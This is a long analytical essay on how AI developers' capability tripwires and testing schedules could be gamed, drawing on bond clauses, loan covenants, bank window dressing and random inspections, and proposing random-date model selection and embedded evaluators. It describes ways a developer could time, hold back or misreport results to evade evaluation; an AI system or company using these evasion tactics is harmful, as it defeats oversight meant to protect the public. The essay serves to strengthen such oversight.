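The software company Okta issued bonds of this kind in June 2020, with a conversion price of about $239. From June 2023 it could repay them early if its shares had closed at or above 130 per cent of that price, about $310, on at least 20 of the previous 30 trading days, "whether or not consecutive", including the last. Presumably the count stops a company from using a brief jump in its share price to justify early repayment, and the last-day condition stops it from relying on a price that has already fallen back.

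A few odd days can defeat a run much more easily than a count. If the clause required 20 days in a row, one low close every 20 days would prevent early repayment forever. Under the 20-of-30 clause, preventing it takes 11 low closes in 30 days. The nearest equivalent in the invented series is eight high readings out of twelve, which the developer reaches in month 11. With a last-day condition added, the tripwire would fire if the developer checked in month 11 but not if it waited until month 12, because that month's reading is 1.9.

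When the window ends can therefore matter as much as the count. Okta could give notice on any day, as long as the previous 30 days qualified. The chipmaker Microchip used the same count to decide when lenders could convert their bonds early, but applied it only to the last 30 trading days of each fiscal quarter. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so Microchip's shares could have closed above the required level on 52 of them (all 33 before the window and 19 within it) without giving lenders the right to convert. An AI developer that adopts a count should apply it to every possible window, or the count will have the same weakness as the snapshot.

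It is hard to say whether the count has prevented abuse. Several other companies have issued bonds with almost the same wording, so both borrowers and lenders seem to find it acceptable. But they negotiate these terms, and each side can refuse a clause that favours the other. When an AI developer writes its own policy, no other party has to agree to the count.

### Four quarters for large banks

US bank regulators use an average to decide when a bank is large enough for stricter supervision. Under the Federal Reserve's 2019 rules, a bank holding company enters the $100 billion category when its total assets average at least that much over four quarters. Leaving is harder because the company must report less than $100 billion in each of four consecutive quarters.

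The average presumably keeps one unusual quarter, such as a temporary flood of deposits, from changing a bank's status. It also delays the response to real growth. If a bank reported assets of $65 billion, $80 billion, $95 billion, $110 billion and $125 billion in successive quarters, its assets would pass $100 billion in the fourth report, but its four-quarter average would not pass that level until the fifth.

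Averaging does not help much if the figures are snapshots. A bank that shrank its balance sheet for a few days at the end of every quarter would lower all four figures, and therefore their average. Similarly, the four quarter-end readings in the invented series average 1.9, although the whole year averages 2.28. A developer that promises to act on an average should therefore include all the progress made during the window, instead of averaging a few readings taken on dates it knows in advance.

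### A moving average for bank capital

Finance professors Calomiris and Herring proposed a moving average for a trigger meant to fire before a bank got into serious trouble. Banks would have to issue contingent convertible bonds, or CoCos, which turn into shares when the bank's capital runs low. The trigger would use the ratio of the market value of the bank's shares to the sum of that value and the bank's debts. If the 90-day average of this ratio fell to 9 per cent, all the CoCos would convert, and existing shareholders would lose much of their stake.

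Calomiris and Herring wanted bank managers to fear this enough to avoid it. They expected managers to sell new shares voluntarily once the ratio fell to around 10.5 per cent. *Why and How to Design a Contingent Convertible Debt Requirement*, a summary of the proposal from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls this incentive the most important reason for having CoCos. Selling shares is not gaming, because it makes the bank safer. Calomiris and Herring wrote in their slides that the average was there "to allow reaction time".

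The average would also have made it hard to manipulate the trigger by moving the ratio for a day or two. If a bank's ratio fell from 12 to 6 per cent for one day, the 90-day average would drop by less than 0.1 percentage points. If the ratio stayed at 6 per cent, the average would reach 10.5 per cent on day 23 and 9 per cent on day 45, so managers would have about three weeks between the two to sell shares. The drawback is that even if the bank's shares became worthless overnight, the average would take 23 days to reach 9 per cent.

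Calomiris and Herring argued that such a requirement, had it existed in 2007, could have prevented the disruptive failures of large financial institutions and the wider collapse after September 2008. The claim is hypothetical and assumes that managers would have sold shares in time, though they might have been tempted to wait for the price to recover. The argument is a reason to take the design seriously, but it doesn't show that the average works.

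Reaction time is useful for an AI tripwire only if the developer uses it to reduce the risk, for example by finishing its safeguards or slowing its research. The developer could instead use that time to delay a release or look for a more favourable benchmark. The developer could make such misuse harder by publishing the average each month, along with a lower level at which it promises to start preparing, like the 10.5 per cent at which managers were expected to act.

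A moving average also reacts faster to a larger acceleration. Suppose a developer's pace has been steady at the baseline and its tripwire fires when the six-month average exceeds twice the baseline. The tripwire fires in the fifth month if the pace jumps to 2.5 times the baseline, and in the second month if it jumps to five times. A tripwire that required six high readings in a row would fire in the sixth month in either case.

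## What do borrowers and banks do when they know the test date?

A company with a bank loan often knows months in advance which day its finances will be tested. The test comes from a financial covenant, a promise in the loan agreement to keep some measure of the company's finances within a limit. Economists also call these covenants tripwires, and they have good data on how companies behave near the limit. Large banks also know their test date in advance, because regulators set some of their capital requirements using figures for the last day of the year.

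### How a covenant works

According to Sidley's *Private Credit Perspectives* (2026), a law firm's guide, a maintenance covenant requires the company to meet a financial limit at regular intervals, typically every quarter. An incurrence test applies only when the company wants to do something specific, such as borrow more, buy another company or pay a dividend, and the company must show that it would still meet the limit afterwards. A safety test before a model's release resembles an incurrence test, while a rate trigger with monthly readings resembles a maintenance covenant.

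Many covenants limit a company's leverage ratio, which is its debt divided by its earnings before interest, tax and some other costs. According to LSTA's *Financial Definitions 101* (2024), a presentation from the loan market's trade association, earnings typically cover the last four quarters, but debt is the balance on a single date. The ratio therefore combines a year-long window with a snapshot, and the snapshot is easier to change. Suppose the limit is 5.0, and a company has earnings of $100 million and debt of $520 million. It could comply by repaying $20 million the day before the test and borrowing it again the day after. (Some covenants subtract the company's cash from its debt, which defeats this particular move.)

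A breach counts as a default even if the company has made every payment. The lender may then cancel the loan, demand its money back and seize whatever the company pledged as security. Lenders rarely go that far (Griffin, Nini and Smith, *Losing Control?*, 2023). They usually look more closely at the company and then waive the breach, sometimes in return for a higher interest rate, a smaller loan or other changes.

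### The missing companies just past the limit

If companies did nothing to avoid a breach, about as many should narrowly fail the test as narrowly pass it. Dichev and Skinner (2002), in *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, checked this with Dealscan, a database of corporate loans. They focused on covenants that set a minimum net worth or a minimum current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term debts), because these seemed to have standard definitions. They measured how far each company was from its limit, plotted the distances in a histogram and looked for a break at zero. They found clear support for the idea that companies act to avoid breaches. They also found that lenders set the limits tightly, and that companies sometimes crossed them without being in financial distress.

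*Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?* (Bordeman and Demerjian, 2022) reproduced the result, though it was sensitive to the width of the histogram's bars. It also held for 2000–2019, except for the most common covenant, the limit on debt relative to earnings.

This exception may be due to poor data. Most researchers estimate a company's ratios from its standard accounts, but loan agreements often use their own definitions. *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* (2024) uses hand-collected data on the actual limits and ratios that companies reported to the SEC between 2000 and 2016. The table shows the share of quarterly observations at various distances from the limit, with distance measured as a percentage of the limit.

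| Distance from the limit | Actual ratios (6,065 observations) | Estimated ratios (51,167 observations) |
|---|---|---|
| 50–100% inside | 28.0% | 21.7% |
| 25–50% inside | 39.2% | 18.8% |
| 0–25% inside | **30.0%** | 18.8% |
| 0–25% outside | **0.6%** | 12.4% |
| 25–50% outside | 0.2% | 7.5% |

In the actual figures, 1,820 observations were just inside the limit and 35 were just outside, a ratio of 52 to 1. The paper also finds significant bunching for covenants on debt relative to earnings, where Bordeman and Demerjian had found none.

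Companies usually start a loan with some room to spare, so fewer of them should be outside the limit than inside, but that would hardly explain a fall from 30 per cent to 0.6 per cent between neighbouring bands. The paper finds moderate evidence that lenders sometimes loosen a limit shortly before a company would breach it, which probably explains some of the gap. Companies disclosed their actual ratios in only about a tenth of the quarters in the original sample, so the figures may not be typical.

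The break at the limit disappears in the estimated ratios, and about 96% of apparent breaches are not real. The oil and gas company Chaparral Energy had to keep its current ratio above 1.0. At the end of 2007 the ratio was 0.69 by standard accounting, which looks like a serious breach, but 1.49 by the loan agreement's definition, which counted unused borrowing capacity as an asset. An outsider who estimates an AI developer's pace from public benchmarks could likewise accuse a developer that is within its threshold, and overlook a suspicious cluster of readings just below the threshold.

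### Real changes and reporting choices

The gap doesn't show whether companies stayed inside the limit by reducing their debts, which is what the lender wants, or only by changing how they reported them.

Some of the changes borrowers make are real. The electronics company Vishay told investors in its report for 2010 that it could defer capital and other discretionary spending to stay within its covenants. Stronger evidence comes from SFAS 160, an accounting reform that loosened many companies' covenants without any action by the companies. *Do Debt Covenants Constrain Leverage Prior to Violation?* reports that companies close to a breach then took on more debt, and that the financially healthy ones accounted for the increase. The covenants had therefore been restraining their borrowing before any breach.

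Other companies adjust their earnings to avoid breaching a debt covenant. *Earnings Management to Avoid Debt Covenant Violations and Future Performance* (Dyreng, Hillegeist and Penalva, 2022) separates accounting choices, such as how soon to record a cost, from real changes to the business, such as cutting research. It found limited evidence that the accounting choices hurt shareholders much, but shareholders were worse off when real changes failed to prevent a breach. Among companies at high risk of a breach, shareholders did better on average when accounting choices had avoided one than when the company breached without trying them.

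This result concerns shareholders, though, and covenants exist to protect lenders. An accounting choice that spares shareholders a costly breach may also deprive the lender of a warning. Similarly, an AI developer's investors could benefit from a favourable choice of benchmark while everyone else lost the protection of the tripwire.

A cluster of AI readings just below a threshold would therefore not prove gaming, since the developer might have slowed its research. To tell gaming from a real slowdown, an outsider would need to know whether the developer had changed its research, its release dates or its choice of metric.

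### What follows a breach, and why breaches have become rarer

Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, compared companies on either side of their limits. After a breach, quarterly investment fell by 13 per cent of its earlier level, or about 1 per cent of the company's capital. The fall was 1.7 per cent of capital for companies new to the lender and 0.2 per cent for long-standing customers. Chava and Roberts concluded that lenders used the threat of demanding repayment to intervene in management.

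The 2024 paper on measurement error disputes that conclusion. Its actual figures also show lower investment after a breach, but only among companies more than 50 per cent from the limit. Companies also seem to choose which side of the limit they end up on, so those just inside and just outside may differ in other ways. These are good reasons to doubt the 13 per cent figure, but they don't show that lenders have no effect, because a sample with only 64 actual breaches could easily have missed a modest effect.

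Companies change more than their investment after a breach. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, found that more of them replaced their chief executives and hired turnaround specialists, and that they also made fewer acquisitions and sharply reduced their debt. Poor performance, rather than the lender's influence, could explain some of these changes.

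According to Griffin and his colleagues, the share of US public companies reporting a covenant breach peaked at 18 per cent in the 2001 recession and has been around 5 per cent since 2012. They found no evidence that companies had become better at manipulating their ratios. The average loan in 2019 had about half as many financial covenants as in 1997, and those that remained had looser limits.

Griffin and his colleagues attribute 61 per cent of the decline to fewer false alarms, which they define as breaches by companies not in distress. The share of companies not in distress that breached a covenant fell from over 5 per cent a year to under 0.5 per cent. Another 25 per cent came from fewer companies being in distress. The rest came from an increase in missed warnings. Covenants used to flag more than 70 per cent of distressed companies, but by the end of the period they flagged only about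 half.

For lenders this may have been a reasonable trade. More than half of the breaches in the sample led to no important change in the loan, so many took time and money for little benefit. Missed warnings are costly too, since lenders recover 7 to 11 percentage points less of their money from a bankrupt company that had not breached a covenant beforehand. But the lender bears that loss itself and can take it into account when it agrees to a looser limit. An AI developer would bear most of the cost of a needless halt, while much of the harm from a missed warning could fall on other people, so the developer will tend to set a looser threshold than those people would want.

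### Springing covenants

Some covenants, called springing covenants, apply only if the company is using enough of its credit on the test date. They usually protect the banks that provide a revolving credit line, from which a company can borrow, repay and borrow again. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, they spread after borrowers with strong bargaining power got lenders of fixed-term loans to give up maintenance covenants altogether. The banks that provided the credit lines insisted on keeping one, but later agreed to test it only when the company had drawn more than a certain amount.

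One covenant reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Financial Covenant Clause in Contracts*, a collection of contract terms, applies if the company has drawn more than 40 per cent of its credit line at the end of the quarter. The company's debt (counting only certain secured debt, less cash) may then be no more than 6.95 times its earnings. If a company with a $100 million line has drawn $60 million all quarter and repays $20 million on the last day, the covenant does not apply, even if its debt is nine times its earnings. It can borrow the money again the next morning. Practical Law (2019), a legal reference service, also notes that a borrower's position at the time of measurement can allow it to avoid these covenants.

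Another clause from Law Insider allows the company to act even after the test date. Letters of credit, bank guarantees that count towards the company's use of the credit line, are excluded from the calculation if the company deposits cash against them within three business days of the end of the test period. A company that discovers on the last day of the quarter that it has drawn too much may still have time to avoid the covenant.

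Such a covenant can still be useful to a bank, because a company that can't find $20 million for one night is probably one the bank most wants to hear from. But the bank then learns mainly whether the company can raise cash at short notice, and little about whether the company has too much debt.

A rate trigger would have the same flaw if it applied only when AI agents were doing more than a stated share of a developer's research on the last day of the quarter, because the developer could pause its agents that day. Measuring their share over the whole quarter would make a one-day pause useless.

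### Adjusted earnings, cure payments and late first tests

Borrowers and lenders also negotiate what counts as earnings. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some borrowers asked to replace a bad quarter's earnings with those from the same quarter a year before. The National Law Review reported that lenders might allow this for two or three quarters, and that a company might be able to choose which ones. Suppose a company with $450 million of debt normally earned $25 million a quarter but only $5 million in the latest one. Its leverage ratio, debt divided by the last four quarters' earnings, would be 5.6 on actual earnings and 4.5 after the substitution. The substitution would let the company meet a limit of 5.0 that it would otherwise breach.

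That may have been sensible in a pandemic, when one terrible quarter was a poor guide to a company's future. AI developers will have equally plausible reasons to leave an unusual model or month out of their figures. These choices matter when the figure is near a threshold, as with the unreleased models in Anthropic's index. A developer should decide in advance which adjustments are allowed, and publish both the adjusted and unadjusted figures.

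Many agreements also allow an equity cure, in which a company's owners repair a breach after the test by putting in more money. They need to put in less if the agreement treats the payment as earnings. A company with earnings of $100 million and debt of $550 million has a debt-to-earnings ratio of 5.5. To get back to 5.0, its owners would have to repay $50 million of debt, but they would need only $10 million if the payment counted as earnings. Because the ratio uses four quarters of earnings, the same $10 million would also help in the next three tests.

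Lenders therefore commonly limit how often a company can use cures, for example to two in any four quarters, and cap each one at the amount the company needs to comply. Without such limits, owners could hide a lasting decline with repeated small payments. An AI developer might similarly want to cancel a breach by adding safeguards afterwards. That could be a good response, but the developer should still report the breach and show that the safeguards address the risk from the faster pace.

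Another concession is to delay the first test. The Canadian drilling company Ensign had a covenant limiting its net debt to 5.0 times its earnings, but testing would not begin until the end of March 2023. Reorg (2022), a credit research firm, calculated that the company was already over the limit in June 2022. The delay gave Ensign nine months to reduce its debt without being in breach. This is useful if the company uses the time to reduce its debt, but the limit doesn't protect lenders until testing begins.

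### Banks that shrink for the new year

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, scores the world's largest banks on how much damage their failure would do. It sorts the highest-scoring banks into buckets, with higher capital requirements for higher buckets. The requirement differs by half a percentage point of risk-weighted assets between most neighbouring buckets, which is $5 billion for a bank with $1 trillion of them. The scores use year-end figures, so a bank just above a boundary can lower its capital requirement by shrinking for a few days. Banks have the same incentive wherever regulators measure their leverage, the ratio of capital to total exposures, only on the last day of a quarter.

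A study by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, whose abstract appears on Mondo Visione, a financial news site, found that several of these banks repeatedly lowered their scores enough to reduce their capital requirements, partly by temporarily cutting their derivatives and dealings with other financial firms. Banks with stronger capital ratios did this less. A few of the banks seem to have avoided the list altogether in some years. According to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*, the Committee's own research attributed about half of the year-end contractions it observed to such window dressing.

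These reductions are real, since the banks held fewer of these positions on the last day of the year. But the risk returns in January, so the lower score is misleading for most of the year. The same is true when a company repays its credit line for one night. If an AI developer paused its research for the week of a reading, the result would be just as misleading, even if the metric were perfectly accurate.

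In March 2024 the Basel Committee (2024) proposed replacing year-end figures with averages over the year. It asked for views on daily, month-end and quarter-end averages, and favoured daily averages as the default. The choice of frequency makes a large difference. Suppose a bank can reduce some of its positions by 20 per cent for five business days at a time, in a year of 250 business days.

| Figure used for the score | Effect of one five-day cut at year-end | Days of cuts needed to lower the figure by 20% |
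|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | 20% | 5 |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 5% | 20 |
| Average of twelve month-ends | 1.7% | 60 |
| Daily average | 0.4% | 250 |

With a daily average, the bank would have to stay smaller all year, which is what the regulator wants.

The Financial Services Forum (2024), which lobbies for the largest US banks, objected that the evidence showed such behaviour for only one of the 13 indicators behind the score, and in only three of the six years examined. It saw no benefit in frequent averaging. Three other industry bodies, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, also denied that the evidence was robust. Banks would have to collect the extra data, so these groups have an interest in saying this. The Forum's point is still a good reason not to assume that all large banks manipulate all their figures. It is less convincing as a defence of year-end figures, because a bank close to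 a boundary may need to lower only one indicator.

In November 2025 the Basel Committee published another round of scores, still based on year-end figures. Even a regulator that calls the behaviour "unacceptable" is slow to change the rule, so an AI developer would do better to use an average over time from the start.

### What an AI developer lacks

Borrowers' reported figures cluster just inside their limits, even though auditors check their yearly accounts and lenders can demand repayment. An AI developer's tripwire has neither protection, so developers could adjust their readings more often than borrowers do. They could also do so less often, because a developer that interprets its own threshold has less need to adjust its readings than a borrower with a fixed numerical limit.

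Loan waivers are also safer because the lender decides whether to grant them. A lender may lose its own money if it ignores a serious breach and may damage a good customer if it punishes a harmless one, so it has reason to investigate and to be lenient only when that seems justified. An AI developer that decides a crossed threshold doesn't matter is waiving a promise it made to others. Its decision may be correct, but the fact that lenders often waive breaches is no reason to trust it.

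A developer could copy a partial remedy from US securities rules. A public company must disclose any covenant breach that existed on the date of its latest balance sheet and has not been repaired since. If the lender has waived the breach for a stated period, the company must disclose how much it owes and how long the waiver lasts. A developer could likewise promise to publish every crossed threshold, including those it decides not to act on, with its reasons and the date it will decide again.

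Lenders can set tight limits because a breach usually leads to closer scrutiny and a negotiation. A developer could do the same by setting a low threshold that gives outside evaluators immediate access to its data, and a higher one that requires a halt. The developer would have less reason to avoid crossing the low threshold, and the evaluators would already know its figures when it approached the higher one. The evaluators would still have less power than a lender, because they would have no loan to call in if the developer ignored them.

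## Who should choose when an AI model is tested, and should the developer know the date?

An AI developer usually knows when its model will be tested and can change the date, because most AI policies and laws tie testing to a release or to a period whose end the developer picks. A bank also knows when regulators will measure it, but it can't move the date.

### Testing intervals in policy and law

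Under its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and better tools. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the clause. Anthropic also meant its tests to trigger a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning would therefore be tested again at four times the compute, before it had used up the sixfold margin.

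A year later, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It said its teams had used the time to improve elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best through prompting, tools and extra training. It judged that the delay posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Its changelog added that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods.

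The three-day overrun made no practical difference, because even at twice the normal pace, three days would bring only six days' worth of ordinary progress. Anthropic itself disclosed the overrun, and its reason is plausible, because the same review found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. But the company responded by adding three months to the testing interval. A two-week grace period would have covered the delay, and more evaluators might have relieved the pressure on the teams. The longer interval also doubles the average time a crossing can go unnoticed, from six or seven weeks to three months, if crossings are equally likely at any time between tests.

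The new rule was looser in another way. Under the October 2024 policy (Anthropic, 2024), the company would "routinely" make a preliminary check of whether a model had gained a factor of four in effective compute, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements, since its last full assessment. If it had, a full assessment would follow, ideally within about a month. The LessWrong post objected to "routinely" and wanted a plain promise of a full assessment at least every six months. A reply from Anthropic's side called this contradictory, since the policy already promised that. The critic seems to be right about the wording. If Anthropic made its preliminary checks every two months, a model could be almost eight months past its last assessment before anyone noticed that another was due, and the assessment itself would take another month.

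Anthropic's current policy sets a schedule for reports rather than tests. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. A model that Anthropic starts using internally just after that date might not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months. To reduce this gap, Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. The 30 days start only when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, so the deadline is later if it takes longer to decide.

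OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved further away from fixed intervals. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Its 2025 version ties testing mainly to deployment, including internal-only use of an agent that substantially advances the frontier. OpenAI can also choose to test a model during development if its forecasts justify that. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The current version (Google DeepMind, 2026) calls for a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, and for checks after later training runs to see whether a new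 version needs another full assessment.

Google DeepMind still sets alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. It is hard to see how the company can set them correctly without knowing when that assessment will be. In 2024 it could work backwards from an interval of three months or a factor of six. Now it says it may test more often, or move the threshold, if the rate of progress makes its safety margin too small. Linking testing to the pace of progress is sensible, but the company has left it optional.

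The law also sets some deadlines, which METR quotes from the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53. Companies that sign the EU code must assess a model fully before putting it on the market, and must update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months if the model is among their most capable on the market. They must also run lighter tests at "appropriate trigger points", which could be set by time, training compute or stage of development. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies, so its deadline is less firm than the EU's six-month one.

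| Policy or law | Growth that requires a test | Calendar interval | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× effective compute | 3 months | – |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4× effective compute | 6 months' worth of later improvements | Discretion of the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | A report every 3–6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model; finding that an internal model is significantly riskier |
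| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2× effective compute | None | Major algorithmic breakthrough |
| OpenAI, 2025 | None | None | Deployment, including some internal agents |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× effective compute | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | – |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | None | None | First external release; checks after later training |
| EU code of practice | Developer may set one | A report every 6 months for top models on the market | Before the model goes on the market |
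| California's SB 53 | None | 3 months for internal use, or the developer's own schedule | Deployment |

Two other developers had fixed testing intervals when METR compared the policies in December 2025. The South Korean company Naver aimed to test every quarter, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold, and Microsoft promised an initial check at least every six months.

### Counting compute or counting months

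An interval between tests that is based on compute gets shorter when progress speeds up. Anthropic estimates that computing power and better algorithms together produced roughly 12-fold growth a year in 2018–24. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes nearly seven months. If progress were twice as fast, it would take about three and a half, so the developer would test twice as often without anyone having to decide that progress had accelerated. A calendar interval would stay the same, so the developer's models could change more between tests.

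However, a compute interval only works if the developer counts the gains that matter. Anthropic's 2024 rule left out improvements made after the main training run. The company said it measured these in months because it had no better metric, and later guessed that they multiplied effective compute by three each year. At that rate, six months of improvements would multiply a model's effective compute by about 1.7. If they came five times as fast, six months would multiply it by nearly 16, and none of that increase would count toward the rule's fourfold threshold.

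Developers have stopped using compute to schedule their tests and have put little in its place, which has become a serious gap. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, and that it was therefore releasing better models more often. This probably helps explain why developers stopped using compute, but not why they did so little to replace it.

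A developer could instead run a cheap set of automated tests every week and start a full assessment when the combined score had risen by a set amount, or after three months, whichever came first. The Epoch index has recently risen by 14 points a year, so a 3.5-point rise would correspond to about three months of progress. Faster gains from any source would then shorten the interval between full assessments, as long as the automated tests were not saturated. If they were, the three-month limit would still apply.

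### Job-training agencies that chose the date

In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), the economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke studied US agencies that could choose when their own results were measured. The agencies trained disadvantaged workers under the Job Training Partnership Act and could earn bonuses for meeting yearly targets, such as the share of trainees who had a job. An agency recorded a trainee's result on the day it formally ended that person's enrolment, which it could do up to 90 days after the training finished.

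Courty and Marschke used trainees' records to check whether the date on which agencies recorded a result depended on the result itself. Agencies tended to promptly record trainees who had found work, and to delay recording those who hadn't in case they found some. They also timed the remaining failures to protect their bonuses. An agency safely above its target for the year, or too far below it to catch up, lost little by recording its failures before the year ended. Courty and Marschke found evidence that this behaviour, besides making the statistics misleading, made the training less effective.

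Anthropic has a similar freedom, since it can publish a Risk Report at any time between three and six months after the last one. Suppose that a developer's true pace is above its threshold, and that each monthly reading has an 80 per cent chance of being above it too. If the date is fixed in advance, the developer has a 20 per cent chance of a reading below the threshold. If it could pick the lowest of the readings at three, four, five and six months, that chance would rise to 59 per cent, assuming independent errors. Anthropic promises to report its evaluation results and other relevant evidence, not just one reading, which should limit this advantage. A developer could remove the advantage by fixing the date of each report when it publishes the previous one.

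The US Department of Labor eventually switched to checking whether trainees had jobs about three months after their enrolment ended. Agencies could still choose the end date, but they no longer knew the result when they chose it.

### Air monitors with a published schedule

Polluters near a US air monitor can't choose when it takes a sample, but they can know the date. Many monitors for particle pollution run one day in every six, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the schedule in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou compared pollution on monitored and unmonitored days, using satellite measurements of particles over the same areas because the monitors collected no data on the days between samples. A six-day cycle moves through all the days of the week, so differences between weekdays and weekends can't explain a gap between monitored and unmonitored days.

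The satellites recorded about 1.6 per cent less particle pollution on monitored days. The difference was greatest when pollution was high and a city was at more risk of violating federal standards. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

In an AI tripwire set at twice the baseline, a 1.6 per cent reduction would only matter for a developer whose true reading was between 2.00 and about 2.03. But Zou's average includes many places with no reason to worry about the standard, and a city has to influence many separate polluters. An AI developer near its threshold controls its own research, releases and tests, so it could probably change its reading by much more. Zou's result still shows that a published date can affect behaviour even when nobody being measured can change the date.

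### When secrecy helps

Edward Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) explains why it is sometimes better to announce an inspection. If the police can watch only some roads and say which ones, drivers will obey the limit there and speed elsewhere. If the police keep the locations secret, each driver weighs the benefit of speeding against the fine and the chance of being caught. A large enough fine will make drivers slow down everywhere, but if the fine is too small, they will speed everywhere, including on the roads the police are watching.

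Suppose an outside evaluator can check a developer's records in four months out of twelve. If the developer knows which months, it will report honestly in those four. If it doesn't know, it faces a one-in-three chance of a check each month. It will then report honestly all year if the penalty for misreporting is more than three times what it gains from a month of misreporting, and not at all if the penalty is smaller. (This assumes that it cares only about the penalty.)

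By this reasoning, surprise checks could backfire under today's scaling policies, because a developer that breaks its own policy may suffer little beyond bad publicity. Even if a surprise check deters nobody, though, it can reveal how a developer behaves when it isn't expecting one, a benefit Lazear's model leaves out. Outsiders need that information to decide whether penalties are necessary.

An evaluator could keep the metric secret instead of the date. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer analysed this in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). In their model, an employer wants effort on two tasks, and the worker knows which is easier but the employer does not. If the worker knows how much each task counts towards pay, he can concentrate on whichever gives the best return. If he doesn't know, and dislikes risk, he will divide his effort more evenly. But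 he then bears more risk for the same total effort, which makes him more expensive to employ. Secrecy is more likely to be worthwhile when the employer badly needs both tasks done, when the worker only slightly prefers one of them, and when measurement errors are small or strongly correlated.

An AI developer that knew its tripwire depended on one benchmark could keep that score down while its models improved in other ways. If an outsider might choose any of five published metrics after the quarter ended, the developer would have to keep all five down. But current measures of AI progress have large errors, and a developer could reasonably object to a halt that depended on which noisy metric the outsider chose. Random selection therefore seems better for choosing which metrics to audit more closely than for deciding whether the tripwire has fired. The evaluator should also publish the choice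 afterwards so that the public can check the result.

### Could evaluators test a developer without warning?

For a test to surprise the developer, somebody else would have to choose the date. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends separating the people who assess models from those who develop them, to make assessments more objective. A separate internal team could pick dates at random, but it would still report to executives who might want a particular result.

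Outside evaluators came closer to having the necessary access in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and it compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

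An evaluator with this kind of access could look at some records without giving the developer time to prepare. Testing a model without notice is harder because it requires computing power and usually help from the developer's staff, and an evaluator who has to ask for both gives notice by asking. An agreed scope may also prevent the evaluator from investigating unexpected findings, unless the agreement allows it.

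Anthropic's experience is the best argument against surprise tests. If three months was too little time for its own staff to do the work well, an outsider who arrived unannounced would probably do worse. The errors would also tend to make the model look weaker than it is, because poor elicitation misses capabilities. For this reason, OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. A rushed surprise test could therefore clear a model that a slower, announced test would have flagged.

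Evaluators can avoid most of this problem by selecting the model as of a date the developer cannot predict, then taking as long as they need to test it. After each quarter, the evaluator would draw one day at random from that quarter. The developer would have to hand over the most capable model it had on that day, finished or not, with the tools its own researchers were using. The evaluator could then spend a month or more on elicitation. The developer would know that testing was under way but could no longer change which model it had on the chosen day.

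Testing on a random date that the developer doesn't know would make short-term gaming much less effective. A developer that knew the date could avoid every test by holding back its best model for one week each quarter. If the date were random, holding the model back for one week in 13 would avoid a given test only 8 per cent of the time, and the chance of avoiding the tests four quarters in a row would be about 1 in 29,000. To be reasonably sure of avoiding them, the developer would have to hold back its models for most of the year, which would slow its research if it also stopped using them internally.

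The developer would need to keep copies of its models and complete records of their use. Under its current policy, Anthropic already plans to collect and maintain logs of all critical AI development activities. The logs would also help the evaluator confirm that the developer had handed over its best available model. A developer could still remove or alter records, but that would be much more serious than postponing a release, and more people would probably have to know about it.

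Random selection also causes delay, because the chosen model would be about six weeks old on average when the quarter ended, before the evaluator had begun. Developers should therefore keep testing new models before they release them or put them to extensive internal use. The developer will inevitably know the date of these tests. An embedded evaluator could also use OpenAI's distinction between quick automated evaluations and slower "deep dives", running the automated set on any day without notice and starting a deep dive if the scores differed much from those the developer had reported.

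Surprise matters less for a rate trigger as the measurement window gets longer. A developer with a week's notice of a test could change which model it submitted, but it could not undo a year of progress. An evaluator measuring the pace of progress over twelve months would gain more from seeing every model trained in that time, including unreleased ones, than from testing without notice.

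## What do earnout disputes show about a party that controls its own results?

Random test dates do not stop a developer from rearranging its work between tests. The buyer of a company has similar freedom under an earnout, in which it pays part of the price later and only if the business reaches agreed targets by a deadline. In *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson*, Will (2024), a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many disputes over company sales, describes the bargain. The buyer is less likely to overpay for a business with an uncertain future. The seller may get a higher price, but gives up control of the business whose results determine the later payment.

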